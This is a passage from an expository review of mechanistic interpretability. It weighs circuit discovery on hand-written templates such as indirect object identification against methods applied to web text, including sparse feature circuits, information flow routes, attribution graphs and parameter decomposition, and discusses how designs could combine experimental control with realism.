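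Olsson and colleagues looked at several such heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, one head helped predict later occurrences of "Dursley", "Potters" and "a small son" by attending to earlier ones. Another attended to the matching word in a sentence's translation, even though the languages order words differently. On random tokens, this head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. A third head sorted invented two-word phrases such as "blue pear" into categories, directing about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category.

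These examples show that a head can do things that the test defining it doesn't measure. Olsson and colleagues describe the examples as anecdotal, and the examples don't show how often the heads do each thing. Olsson and colleagues also make the broader claim that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. Ablation supports this in small models without MLP blocks, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

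Ablation on artificial data has since produced strong effects. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the induction heads from three models predicting synthetic sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion got much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Natural language is harder, according to the paper, because a word such as "the", or the "San" in "San Francisco", can be followed by many different words in one text, so finding an earlier occurrence isn't enough to predict what comes next.

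In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured what all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend to in four novels. About 60 per cent of attention went to attention sinks, tokens that mainly absorb spare attention, such as the marker at the start of the text. The table shows where some of the remaining attention went.

| Target of attention | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
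| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words further back | 17.3% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |

Textbook induction is therefore a small part of what attention does on prose, but attention throughout the model favours tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. These tokens received 1.7 times as much attention as others at the same distance, and 3.8 times as much when the tokens before the two occurrences also matched. A few heads specialise in this, and one put about half of its attention on such tokens.

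Oskin also found 16 heads whose attention to earlier occurrences of the current word helped predict the next word. These heads did better than a rule that always copied the word after the latest occurrence. They sometimes attended to an occurrence whose preceding words didn't match those before the current word, often one from the same scene or about the same person. This fits the flexible matching that Olsson and colleagues reported, and Oskin's evidence comes from far more text.

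The census gives reason to revise the idea that each head has one job. Oskin sorted attention into twelve operations, and the median head's main operation received only 23 per cent of its attention. But a head can still have a single role when described another way. Head 10.7 would probably look mixed in such a census, because the word it suppresses can be anywhere in the context. Oskin also didn't ablate any heads, so the shares measure where attention goes, not how much each operation affects the predictions.

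### What an average over a corpus leaves out

Averaging over a corpus can hide a component's rare uses, just as averaging over mixed templates can hide a connection that matters for only a few prompts. If a head does something different on 1 per cent of tokens, and its effect is as large there as on other tokens, a description that misses this use would still explain 99 per cent of the head's effect. If the rare use matters only in legal documents or computer code, a sample of novels might not contain it.

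Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, used another method to measure what averages miss. For each head, they calculated the average attention from one word to another over a corpus and replaced the head's actual behaviour with what this average predicts. Early in training, doing this to every head in Pythia models left the loss on real text unchanged. Around the time induction appeared, the replacement began to raise the loss, and this effect then grew. When they ranked heads by distance from their average behaviour, heads already known for in-context learning clustered near the top. A corpus average can therefore describe a model well early in training but later miss much of what the model does with a particular text.

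Ablating a head over a corpus has a related problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, notes that one head may have several functions depending on the context. Ablating the head disrupts all of them, so the result shows that the head matters but not what it does. CSPA avoids part of this problem by removing everything the head does except the proposed function.

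Even a complete account of one head would explain only part of a circuit. Copy suppression describes what head 10.7 does once the model is about to repeat a word, but not which components made that prediction. On IOI prompts they are mainly the name movers, and in other text they could be different heads or MLP blocks. McDougall and colleagues also say that they can't predict exactly when the head will suppress a word or how strongly. To explain a whole completion, researchers would need to trace the connections between components in ordinary text.

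The remaining 23 per cent of head 10.7's effect could come from many small inaccuracies or from a second role. McDougall and colleagues think the head is unlikely to have a fundamentally different reason to attend to a word. When they removed the predicted word's direction from the signal that guides the head's attention, the attention fell most in the cases where that direction was important. But they checked this only on the 5 per cent of completions where the head was most useful, so the head could still have a second role in the other 95 per cent.

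## Finding circuits in web text without written templates

Researchers normally need a behaviour, a corrupted prompt and a wrong answer to find a circuit, but ordinary text comes with none of these. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model predicts "to" in "They asked us to leave before the concert ended".

Nobody has labelled this prediction as an example of any behaviour. The model might rely on the verb "asked", on the whole phrase "asked us", or on both, and it might predict another "to" in the same document for a different reason. With a template, the researcher chooses one task in advance and writes every prompt to pose it.

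There is no obvious corrupted version either. If the researcher replaces "asked" with "told", "to" is still right. Replacing it with "saw" makes "to" unlikely but also changes the sentence's meaning. Each change would isolate a different part of the computation, and the researcher would have to choose one for every sentence.

The logit difference also needs a wrong answer. In IOI this is the other name, but "They asked us" could continue with "if", "about" or "for" instead of "to", and the circuit found would depend on which of these the researcher chose as the wrong answer.

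### Letting the corpus define the behaviours

One solution is to group predictions by how the model seems to make them, and treat each group as a behaviour. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, did this as part of a theory of why larger models improve so predictably. They suppose that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it can use most often. To look for such skills, they took four steps:

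1. Run the smallest Pythia model on text from the Pile and keep 10,000 tokens to which it gave a probability of more than about 90 per cent.
2. For each token, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Sort the tokens into 400 groups, so that tokens with similar gradients end up together.

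If the model uses the same weights for two predictions, a change in those weights should affect both similarly. The researchers left out tokens the model could predict by copying a sequence from earlier in the text, because these were very common and were hard to group with this method.

They read the groups and found that many, though not all, were coherent. In most groups the model predicts the same token every time, usually for a shared reason. Some groups are more abstract. In one, the model continues a numbered sequence, and the correct number varies. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one group contains commas after phrases such as "One day", and another contains nouns that the story has already mentioned.

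They also tried the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different ones, but the group sizes did not match the known frequencies of the subtasks. The number of examples per subtask should have fallen with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.4, but the group sizes gave an exponent of about 1.1. The method can therefore find real divisions but give wrong estimates of how common each one is.

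The grouping assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues call probably unrealistic. They found that the loss on most tokens improves at several different model sizes, as it would if several skills contributed. The groups also cover only tokens that the model predicts well, which are very common but contribute little to its average loss. Each group is a set of examples in which someone could look for a circuit, not a circuit itself.

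### Circuits for groups of predictions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) took that next step with Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads or MLP blocks. Because an autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, they write each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, and allow error terms in the circuit too. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

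For paired prompts, they measure a feature's effect by patching in its value from the corrupted prompt. For web text, they set the feature to zero:

effect(a) = m(x with a = 0) − m(x), where m = −log P(next token).

The correct next token is the one that actually follows in the Pile, so researchers don't need to choose a wrong answer. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.95 after a numbered list, and 0.60 when one feature is set to zero. The metric, the token's negative log probability, rises from 0.05 to 0.51, so the feature's effect is 0.46. In practice, researchers estimate all the effects at once from gradients. They then add up each feature's effects over all the positions in a text, average over the texts in the group, and keep the features and connections above a threshold.

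They formed the groups using activations, the effects of features, or, as Michaud and colleagues had done, gradients. With gradients they could group 100,000 tokens. This produced thousands of groups, each with a circuit, without anyone having to write a prompt.

One group contains predictions of "to" before a verb. Its circuit contains two mechanisms, although the group looked like a single behaviour. One mechanism responds to verbs and adjectives that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". The two remain partly separate until the last layer, where both affect the output.

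Another group contains numbered sequences. Its circuit includes features that map any number or letter to the next one, and narrower features that detect a repeated pattern. For example, if "3" came after "Chapter" earlier in the text, a narrow feature retrieves the "3" when "Chapter" appears again. The two kinds combine in a later feature that specifically promotes "4".

In both examples, grouping by the model's internal state still put different mechanisms together. Averaging over a mixture of templates causes the same problem. Here the researchers could see the different mechanisms because they had labelled the features and read the circuit, which would be slow to repeat for thousands of circuits.

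Using zeros and −log P also makes these circuits broader than template circuits. Unlike the logit difference, −log P counts any feature that makes the next token more likely, including features that only help the model recognise the language or the kind of document. Zeros can give noisy results, as they did on IOI.

### How well the feature circuits hold up

Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of their groups and circuits "an important open problem", and they judge the examples mostly by inspection. They measured faithfulness on templates for subject–verb agreement, where fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance. With neurons instead of features, explaining half took about 1,500 nodes. But the 86-node circuit they labelled by hand for agreement across a clause had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it was small enough to read but left out most of the behaviour.

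A stronger test used real biographies, each labeled with the person's profession. The researchers trained a classifier to separate professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. They found the classifier's circuit with the zeroing method and judged 55 of its 67 features irrelevant to profession. They then removed those features and tested the classifier on biographies of men and women in both jobs.

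| | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender, and removing the features nearly stopped it from doing so. The zeroing method can therefore find features that matter on real text. The test is weaker evidence about circuits, because the researchers removed whole features and did not test the connections between them.

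The paper doesn't compare a web-text circuit with a template circuit for the same behaviour. The closest it comes is noting that the features for sequences and repetition have functions similar to those of attention heads that earlier researchers had found with curated prompts. Researchers could make the comparison directly, because the agreement circuits use the same model and features. For a fair comparison, they would have to use zeros and −log P on the templates as well. Otherwise the two circuits could differ only because the methods did.

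In Pythia-70M, the circuits for agreement templates like "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like" shared over 85 per cent of their features. They overlapped less with the circuits for "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers", where the noun that determines the verb is the last word. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small, that it matters whether the model has to carry the noun's number forward. However, the Pythia-70M circuits for both kinds of template shared many features for detecting the noun's number and choosing the verb.

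### Tracing information without a corrupted prompt

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid the corrupted prompt by measuring how much each component contributes to a sum. A transformer builds every vector in the residual stream by addition. After an attention layer, for example, the vector at one position is the sum of what was already there and what each head brought from each word. If the total is y = z₁ + … + z_m, the importance of one contribution is

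proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖, 0)

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / Σ proximity(z_k, y), summed over k,

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Take two contributions, (3, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to (4, 1). The total has a length of 5. The first contribution is at a distance of 2 from the total and the second at a distance of 3, so their proximities are 3 and 2 and their importances 0.6 and 0.4.

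The method starts from the final vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. It keeps every contribution above a threshold, moves to the vectors those contributions came from, and repeats this step until it reaches the input words. It needs only one run of the model. The method took 5 seconds for 50 IOI prompts, compared with the 8 minutes reported for patching with ACDC.

The calculation doesn't use a chosen behaviour or answer, so the researchers could apply it to any text. They ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a corpus of web pages. In several layers, by far the most important heads mainly move information from the previous token. Other important heads in the early layers join the pieces of words that the tokenizer split.

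The pattern of important components depended more on the current word than on the next one. For function words such as prepositions, the researchers could often tell the part of speech from this pattern alone. Nouns, verbs and other content words were harder to tell apart, perhaps because the model uses more of the context to process them.

The sample also contained a pattern that nobody had designed a prompt to find. Most attention heads and MLP blocks outside the first and last few layers contributed almost nothing at the first full stop in a text. For later words, that position worked like the marker that opens a text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

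Ferrando and Voita found that different components were important for different kinds of text. The heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on C4, and the important heads for computer code and for languages other than English were different again. A web sample therefore doesn't guarantee broad coverage. Someone who looked only at C4 would have little reason to study the addition heads, which stood out on a set of arithmetic prompts.

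### The argument against patching with templates

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with published template circuits, but they used the template prompts for this comparison. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of the heads from the 2022 circuit, along with several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. Subtracting the results for sentences with three different names removed these generic heads. It also removed the previous token heads, which were important for both kinds of sentence.

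Ferrando and Voita object to the corrupted prompts for the Greater-Than task, in which the starting year ends in "01". They found that the heads for this task were about as important on those prompts as on the originals. They point out that these prompts still require a greater year, since "00" would be wrong. When the starting year ended in "00" instead, the same heads became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a template that someone has to choose.

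The result shows that the choice of contrast matters, but not that "01" was a bad choice. Importance measures how much a head contributes to the total, while patching also depends on what information the head carries. A head could contribute equally on "1732" and "1701" while passing on a different year each time. Patching would detect that difference even though the importance scores would be the same.

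Their own measure has other limits. A contribution that points against the total scores zero, so the method is poorly suited to finding components that suppress something, as head 10.7 does in copy suppression. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to a particular word. The evidence for the routes is mainly that they agree with known circuits. Agreement on IOI is reassuring, but it can't confirm a route through a sentence nobody has studied by patching.

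Other researchers have since used the method together with path patching. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, lists as an advantage that the method needs no paired prompts, and as a disadvantage that it tends to produce larger circuits with more generic components. The two methods mostly supported the same conclusions in that study.

### Tracing any prompt through a replacement model

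*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a third approach, which makes the model itself easier to trace, and used it to study simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. The researchers first train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks with only a few features active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning, as with sparse autoencoders.

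*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to turn this into a circuit for one prompt:

1. Run the prompt and replace each MLP block with its transcoder.
2. Add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the output is exactly the same as before.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for this prompt.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on later features and on the chosen output.

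Once those values are fixed, the effects between features add up. For example, a feature's input of 2.0 might consist of 1.2 from one word of the prompt, 0.5 from an earlier feature and 0.3 from an error term. The resulting network of features and effects is an attribution graph. The paper limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, because larger ones take too much memory.

Instead of defining a task, researchers choose a prompt and an output token to trace. The method works on any prompt, but because researchers choose the prompts, a collection of graphs isn't necessarily a representative sample of ordinary text. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for several open-weights models, and researchers from five organisations describe replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs.

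### How much of a prediction the graphs explain

The error terms make the replacement model exact on one prompt, but nobody knows what they represent. Researchers therefore measure how much of the graph depends on them. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input words to the output through features alone. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or words instead of errors, averaged over nodes with more weight on influential ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports both scores, averaged over 100 prompts, for different ways of choosing the active features.

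| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 0.902 | 0.617 | 360 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 0.894 | 0.577 | 360 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 0.889 | 0.578 | 289 |

Even in the best case, about 38 per cent of the influence passes through at least one error term. The completeness scores are higher because they count each step separately. If every step on a path lost 10 per cent to errors, only 59 per cent would remain after five steps.

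A graph with a high score may still be too complicated to understand. Knowledge Atlas, a set of third-party notes on the method, reports that about 25 per cent of prompts give satisfying insight. This figure is second-hand and depends on someone's judgement of what counts as insight, so it isn't comparable with a faithfulness score. If it is roughly right, publishing only the clearest graphs could mislead readers about how the model handles ordinary prompts.

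Combining graphs across prompts is difficult because each graph has its own error terms and fixed attention weights. An average score over 100 prompts, like those in the table, measures the quality of the graphs but doesn't produce a circuit they share. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) addresses an earlier obstacle, the time it takes to label a graph by hand, by automatically sorting related features into labelled groups. With consistent labels, researchers could at least count how often the same kind of feature appears across prompts.

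Attribution graphs would also be hard to compare with the IOI circuit, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. A graph could show the name movers copying "Mary" but would leave out how the S-inhibition heads direct their attention to that name. ACC++ traces that step, though it leaves the MLP blocks unexplained.

### Decomposing the weights

The methods described so far explain activations, which change with every prompt. Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights, which stay the same, to find which parts each prediction depends on. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested an early version mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, that they had trained on the Pile.

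They write each weight matrix as a sum of many simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, summed over c.

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, V_c, and writes along one direction in its output, U_c. A second network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each subcomponent is for each token in the training text. Training rewards a decomposition in which few subcomponents are necessary at a time and removing the others preserves the model's predictions.

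The researchers remove all the unnecessary subcomponents together, but they also remove random amounts of each and search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both might leave the output unchanged, while removing only one would alter it, so the stricter test counts both as necessary.

This strictness should make it easier to combine circuits from different prompts. If the circuit for one prompt works whichever other parts of the model are present, adding the parts needed for a second prompt can't break it. The original IOI circuit lacked this property, which is why it could outperform the full model on sentences that repeated both names.

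The decomposition produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, and a token needed 205 of them on average. On held-out text, the original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together had a loss of 2.72. With only the necessary ones, the loss was 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that loss after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so the subcomponents the method marks as necessary leave out much of what the model learned later.

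The decomposition was also only partly robust to the worst-case removals. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but they also don't claim theirs is robust enough.

### Why a small circuit can mislead

To find circuits, the researchers went back to particular prompts. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that kept this probability high, first without the worst-case test and then with it.

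| Circuit | Rest removed | Rest partly removed at random | Rest removed in the most damaging way found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is easy to understand. Four of its six subcomponents carry the female gender of "princess" to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". By the usual standard it would count as an excellent circuit, and it gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did.

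But the six subcomponents do almost nothing to suppress other continuations. When the researchers restored some of the missing parts in an unhelpful combination, the prediction disappeared. The larger circuit held up much better, although its 0.443 is still below the full model's 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same weakness probably affects much of the earlier circuit research, including any study that simply removes everything outside the circuit and checks the answer.

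A second prompt gave a more direct example. In "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing a few subcomponents from the attention output in layer 1 of the full model reduced this to 0.015. Removing the same subcomponents from a circuit of 158, with everything outside the circuit switched off, left the probability close to 1, so switching off the rest of the model had made important subcomponents look irrelevant.

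The worst-case test is very demanding, however, because those combinations of removed parts never occur in ordinary use. A circuit that fails the test doesn't fully account for the prediction, but it may still identify the main route to the answer. In the princess example, the six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit.

### Prompts after the decomposition

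Bushnaq and colleagues also traced "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". The worst-case test left a circuit of 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit, 95 also appear in the prince circuit at the same positions, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44. The two circuits share the subcomponents that respond to "lost", but not the ones that carry information about women. When they ran the princess prompt with the small circuit from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They suggest that male pronouns may be the default in this model.

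This comparison works because the two sentences differ by one word, as a clean and a corrupted prompt do. The researchers used web text to divide the model into subcomponents, but they used short, matched sentences to explain a particular behaviour. The subcomponents may depend less on any one template, since the researchers found them without templates. The circuits still come from a few sentences, which don't show how often the model uses the same pathways for pronouns in the Pile.

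They tested one subcomponent more widely by editing it. It responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. They then compared the edit's side effects on other text with those of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 947 examples caused fewer side effects than the edit, but the edit caused fewer than fine-tuning on 10 examples when measured across the whole dataset. This suggests that the subcomponent has a fairly specific role on real text.

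The results don't show whether parameter decomposition would recover a known template circuit, because the researchers trained their own model and the published circuits for IOI and Greater-Than are for GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers decomposed a single layer of GPT-2 small, but the IOI circuit runs through most of its layers.

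## Experimental control against realism, and designs that combine them

Bushnaq and colleagues used web text to divide a small model into parts, and used short, matched sentences to explain what the parts do. Most of the other studies rely mainly on one kind of data, and there are good arguments for each kind.

### Why researchers want control

A language model uses many circuits at once on any input. When it processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some of its parts detect that the text is English, some predict that a name comes next, and others make any name already in the text more likely. It also tends to favour "John", which is two to three times as common as "Mary". Comparing this sentence with one that differs only in the second "John" cancels most of these effects, so a researcher can study the choice between the names without explaining the rest. An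 ordinary paragraph has no matching version to compare it with, so the effects of all these circuits remain mixed together.

Word frequency also tends to correlate with sentence structure in ordinary text. The best-known person in an article may also be the subject of most of its sentences, so a model could predict that name from frequency, from grammar or from both. With a template, a program can put every name in every slot equally often. Suppose sentence structure adds s to the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and the more common name gets a bonus of 0.9. If each name is the right answer half the time, the bonus cancels out and the average difference is s. If the more common name is right in 80 per cent of a corpus sample, the average is s + 0.54. Ablating a component that only favours common names would then lower the average, so the component would look like part of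 the circuit.

Corrupted prompts are also hard to build for real data. According to *CircuitKIT*, this is true even of data with a regular form, such as a spreadsheet of questions and answers, and is the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely to its standard tasks. Sometimes too many corrupted versions are possible. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) studied sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", where the model has to work out who "she" is. Changing the pronoun, swapping the professions or doing both would each have isolated a different part of the circuit. They therefore decided against matched pairs for this task and replaced activations with averages over all the variants.

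### Why researchers want realism

People want to explain a model so that they can predict or change what it does with users' inputs, which are not IOI templates. For example, removing a bias from a model that screens job applications requires knowing which circuit it uses on those applications, and a high faithfulness score on a template doesn't show this.

Holding any feature of the prompts fixed can also hide a mechanism that the model would use if that feature varied. For example, a model might use the word "and" to pick the right name when "and" joins the two names, and otherwise keep track of who did what. If "and" joins the names in every prompt, researchers will never see the second mechanism.

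I don't think either argument defeats the other, because they bear on different claims.

 

A researcher who wants to show that a model uses a particular cue has to change that cue and as little else as possible. Showing that the model usually relies on the cue requires a sample of text in which other cues were also available.

### One prediction in a template, a paraphrase and a news story

The IOI template above fixes nearly everything. There are two people, each name is one token, "and" joins the names, and the sentence breaks off where a name should come. The corrupted version changes one word, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" measures the choice between the names.

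The paraphrase "Mary went to the store with John. It was hot, so John bought a drink and gave it to" still has two people and mentions "John" twice. But "and" no longer joins the names, and the two mentions of "John" are further apart. If a researcher found a different circuit for this prompt, they couldn't tell which change was responsible.

Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" still gives a usable corrupted version, and the logit difference still applies. However, the logit difference ignores "her", a natural continuation that competes strongly with the names. If the model gives "her" a probability of 60 per cent, "Mary" 20 per cent and "John" 1 per cent, the logit difference is the logarithm of 20/1, or 3.0. Ablating a head that raises the probability of pronouns might change these probabilities to 30, 40 and 2 per cent. The logit difference would stay at 3.0, while the loss on "Mary"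 would fall from 1.6 to 0.9 and the KL divergence from the original predictions would be about 0.2. The loss and the KL divergence reflect the change, but neither shows that the choice between the two names was unaffected. A study of paraphrases therefore needs the logit difference and at least one of the other two metrics.

News stories vary in almost every feature that a template holds fixed. Suppose the model has to predict the last word of an invented sentence, "Alvarez had lent the car to Chen in March, and when Alvarez asked for it back, a lawyer replied on behalf of Chen". The sentence includes a third person, the lawyer, and each name may take several tokens. Earlier paragraphs have probably mentioned both Alvarez and Chen, so a rule that removes repeated names would remove both. The model could also predict "Chen" from the events in the story, since the person who has the car is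 the one who needs a lawyer.

Changing the second "Alvarez" to "Okafor" wouldn't make "Chen" much less likely, because Chen still has the car. The logit difference between "Chen" and "Alvarez" would ignore "his" and "the", which are equally reasonable continuations. The loss and the KL divergence still apply, but components that merely recognise the phrase "on behalf of" also affect them. Ablation becomes cruder too, since the researcher can replace an activation only with zeros or an average over the whole corpus.

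### Circuits for prompts of different lengths

Haklay and colleagues address one obstacle in this example, which is that words with the same role don't always have the same position. Most automatic methods avoid the problem by adding up a connection's scores over all positions, then including the connection everywhere or nowhere. Opposite scores at different words can then cancel, as they can between templates. Adding up scores can also rank a connection that scores 0.5 at each of twelve words (6 in total) above one that scores 5 at a single crucial word.

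To measure these effects, Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections for IOI in GPT-2 small in several ways. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1 per cent of the connections in the top 1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent when only the sample of prompts changed. Adding up each connection's scores over positions, instead of taking its largest score, changed 17.5 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent when only the sample changed.

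Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) treats each component at each position as a separate node. It also scores the links that carry information between positions inside an attention head. A head at the final "to" has a query, and every word up to that point supplies a key and a value. The query and keys determine how much the head attends to each word, and the values determine what it takes from them. To score the value link from "Mary", PEAP recalculates the head's output with only that value taken from the corrupted prompt, then multiplies the change in output by the slope of the metric, as ordinary attribution patching does.

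The extra detail makes the graph much larger. For an IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, the graph has about 593,000 connections, compared with 32,491 if it doesn't distinguish token positions. In Llama-3-8B, it has about 26 million.

All Greater-Than prompts have the same number of tokens, so the researchers could average their scores position by position. For IOI they needed a schema, which is a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order. Their handmade schema for ABBA prompts has nine spans:

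When / Mary / and / John / went / to the store, / John / gave a drink / to

A longer phrase in another template still fills a single span. The score of a connection between two spans is the sum of the scores between their tokens, averaged over the prompts. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers replace each connection between spans with all the corresponding connections between tokens. The circuit therefore still does not distinguish positions within a span, and opposite effects inside "to the store," can still cancel.

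Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the model being studied, so the researchers automated it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. Claude proposed a schema for each of three groups of five prompts, then combined the three into one. If the combined schema failed on 20 per cent or more of the 15 prompts, the process started again. Claude then divided each prompt in the dataset into the schema's spans, and an automatic check removed prompts with missing tokens or spans in the wrong order.

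A division that makes sense to a reader may not suit the model under study. In a second version, the researchers therefore used gradients to estimate which tokens most influenced that model's output, and marked those tokens. They asked Claude to give a token its own span if its role was marked in many prompts. On Greater-Than, the schema without marks put all four digits of the starting year into one span, while the schema with marks separated the first two digits from the last two, as the handmade schema did. The task requires this division because only the last two digits limit the answer.

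Haklay and colleagues ran the process three times for each task and kept the best run. In the runs they kept, 92 to 100 per cent of prompts passed the automatic check, and a human annotator agreed with 82 to 100 per cent of the span assignments. In the worst run, only 48 per cent of prompts passed. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not meet the thresholds.

### How the schemas compare

The researchers compared circuits from handmade schemas, from automatic schemas with and without marks, and from a method that ignores position. Their main measure was hard faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most probable next token. Circuits with any kind of schema reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than the position-blind circuits, and on Greater-Than they were orders of magnitude smaller. Part of the difference in size follows from the definitions,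 because a position-blind circuit that includes a connection must include it at every position.

The automatic schemas with marks gave circuits about as faithful as the handmade ones. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, their circuits were slightly more faithful in the main comparison, but the schemas did not differ significantly over all three runs. The handmade schema generally did best on the sentences about doctors and nurses from the Winobias dataset. These are the most varied prompts in the study, and the case for replacing human judgement is weakest on them, even though automation would be most useful for varied prompts.

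A circuit could do better on Winobias than the model it is meant to explain, as on the IOI sentences that repeat both names. In the example about apples, "she" is the doctor, but Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped answer on 65 per cent of such prompts. The researchers kept only the prompts it got wrong, yet small circuits often answered them correctly. The circuits gave the stereotyped answer more often as connections were added. The researchers suggest that some components support both answers, but they did not examine those components.

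Tests of schemas so far have been easier than tests on ordinary text would be. The prompts come from 15 templates for IOI, one for Greater-Than and 33 for Winobias. For each task, the researchers randomly drew 500 prompts for discovery and 500 for testing, without reserving any templates for testing.

Spans can vary in length, but a schema also requires them to appear in the same order in every prompt. ABBA and BABA prompts need separate schemas, because a shared one would have to put both names in the same span and mix their signals. The paraphrase above would need another schema, because "went to the store" now comes between the names. No schema of this kind would fit a collection of news stories, because they differ in structure.

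### Other combinations

A simpler design is to find a circuit on templates and confirm it on corpus sentences, as researchers did when they tested the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b on phrases from Wikipedia. How much this shows depends on how researchers choose the sentences. If they keep only sentences that resemble the template, they mostly repeat the first experiment with new words. For a stronger test, they could state in advance which sentences should engage the circuit, then use every matching sentence in a random sample. Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting from behaviours found in a corpus and writing matched prompts to test what the examples have in common.

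Researchers could also search a corpus for pairs that already match, such as "The roof of the church was" and "The roofs of the church were". Few natural sentences differ by exactly one word, so most pairs would match only in grammar, length and word frequency. Patching between them would require a way to align their words, such as a schema. The search would still favour short, formulaic sentences, because those are the easiest to match.

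A third design holds out whole templates for testing, as Mueller and colleagues do for IOI in their benchmark. If researchers split prompts at random, nearly every template appears in both halves, so the test covers new names but not new sentence frames. With 15 templates, they could find a circuit on 12 and test it on the other three, then rotate until they have tested every template. They should report each template's score, because an average can hide a failure on one template.

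The number of templates limits the conclusion more than the number of prompts does. If a circuit passes on 15 new templates drawn at random from a larger collection, the researcher can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it would fail on less than about 18 per cent of that collection. The circuit would have to pass on 59 templates to bring that limit down to 5 per cent. This calculation also assumes there is a collection to draw from, whereas *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes the space of possible templates as effectively unbounded. Templates by the same writer may also share a cue that nobody noticed, as the original 15 IOI templates share "and". Holding out every template with a particular construction would be a harder and more informative test.

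### The same dispute in neuroscience

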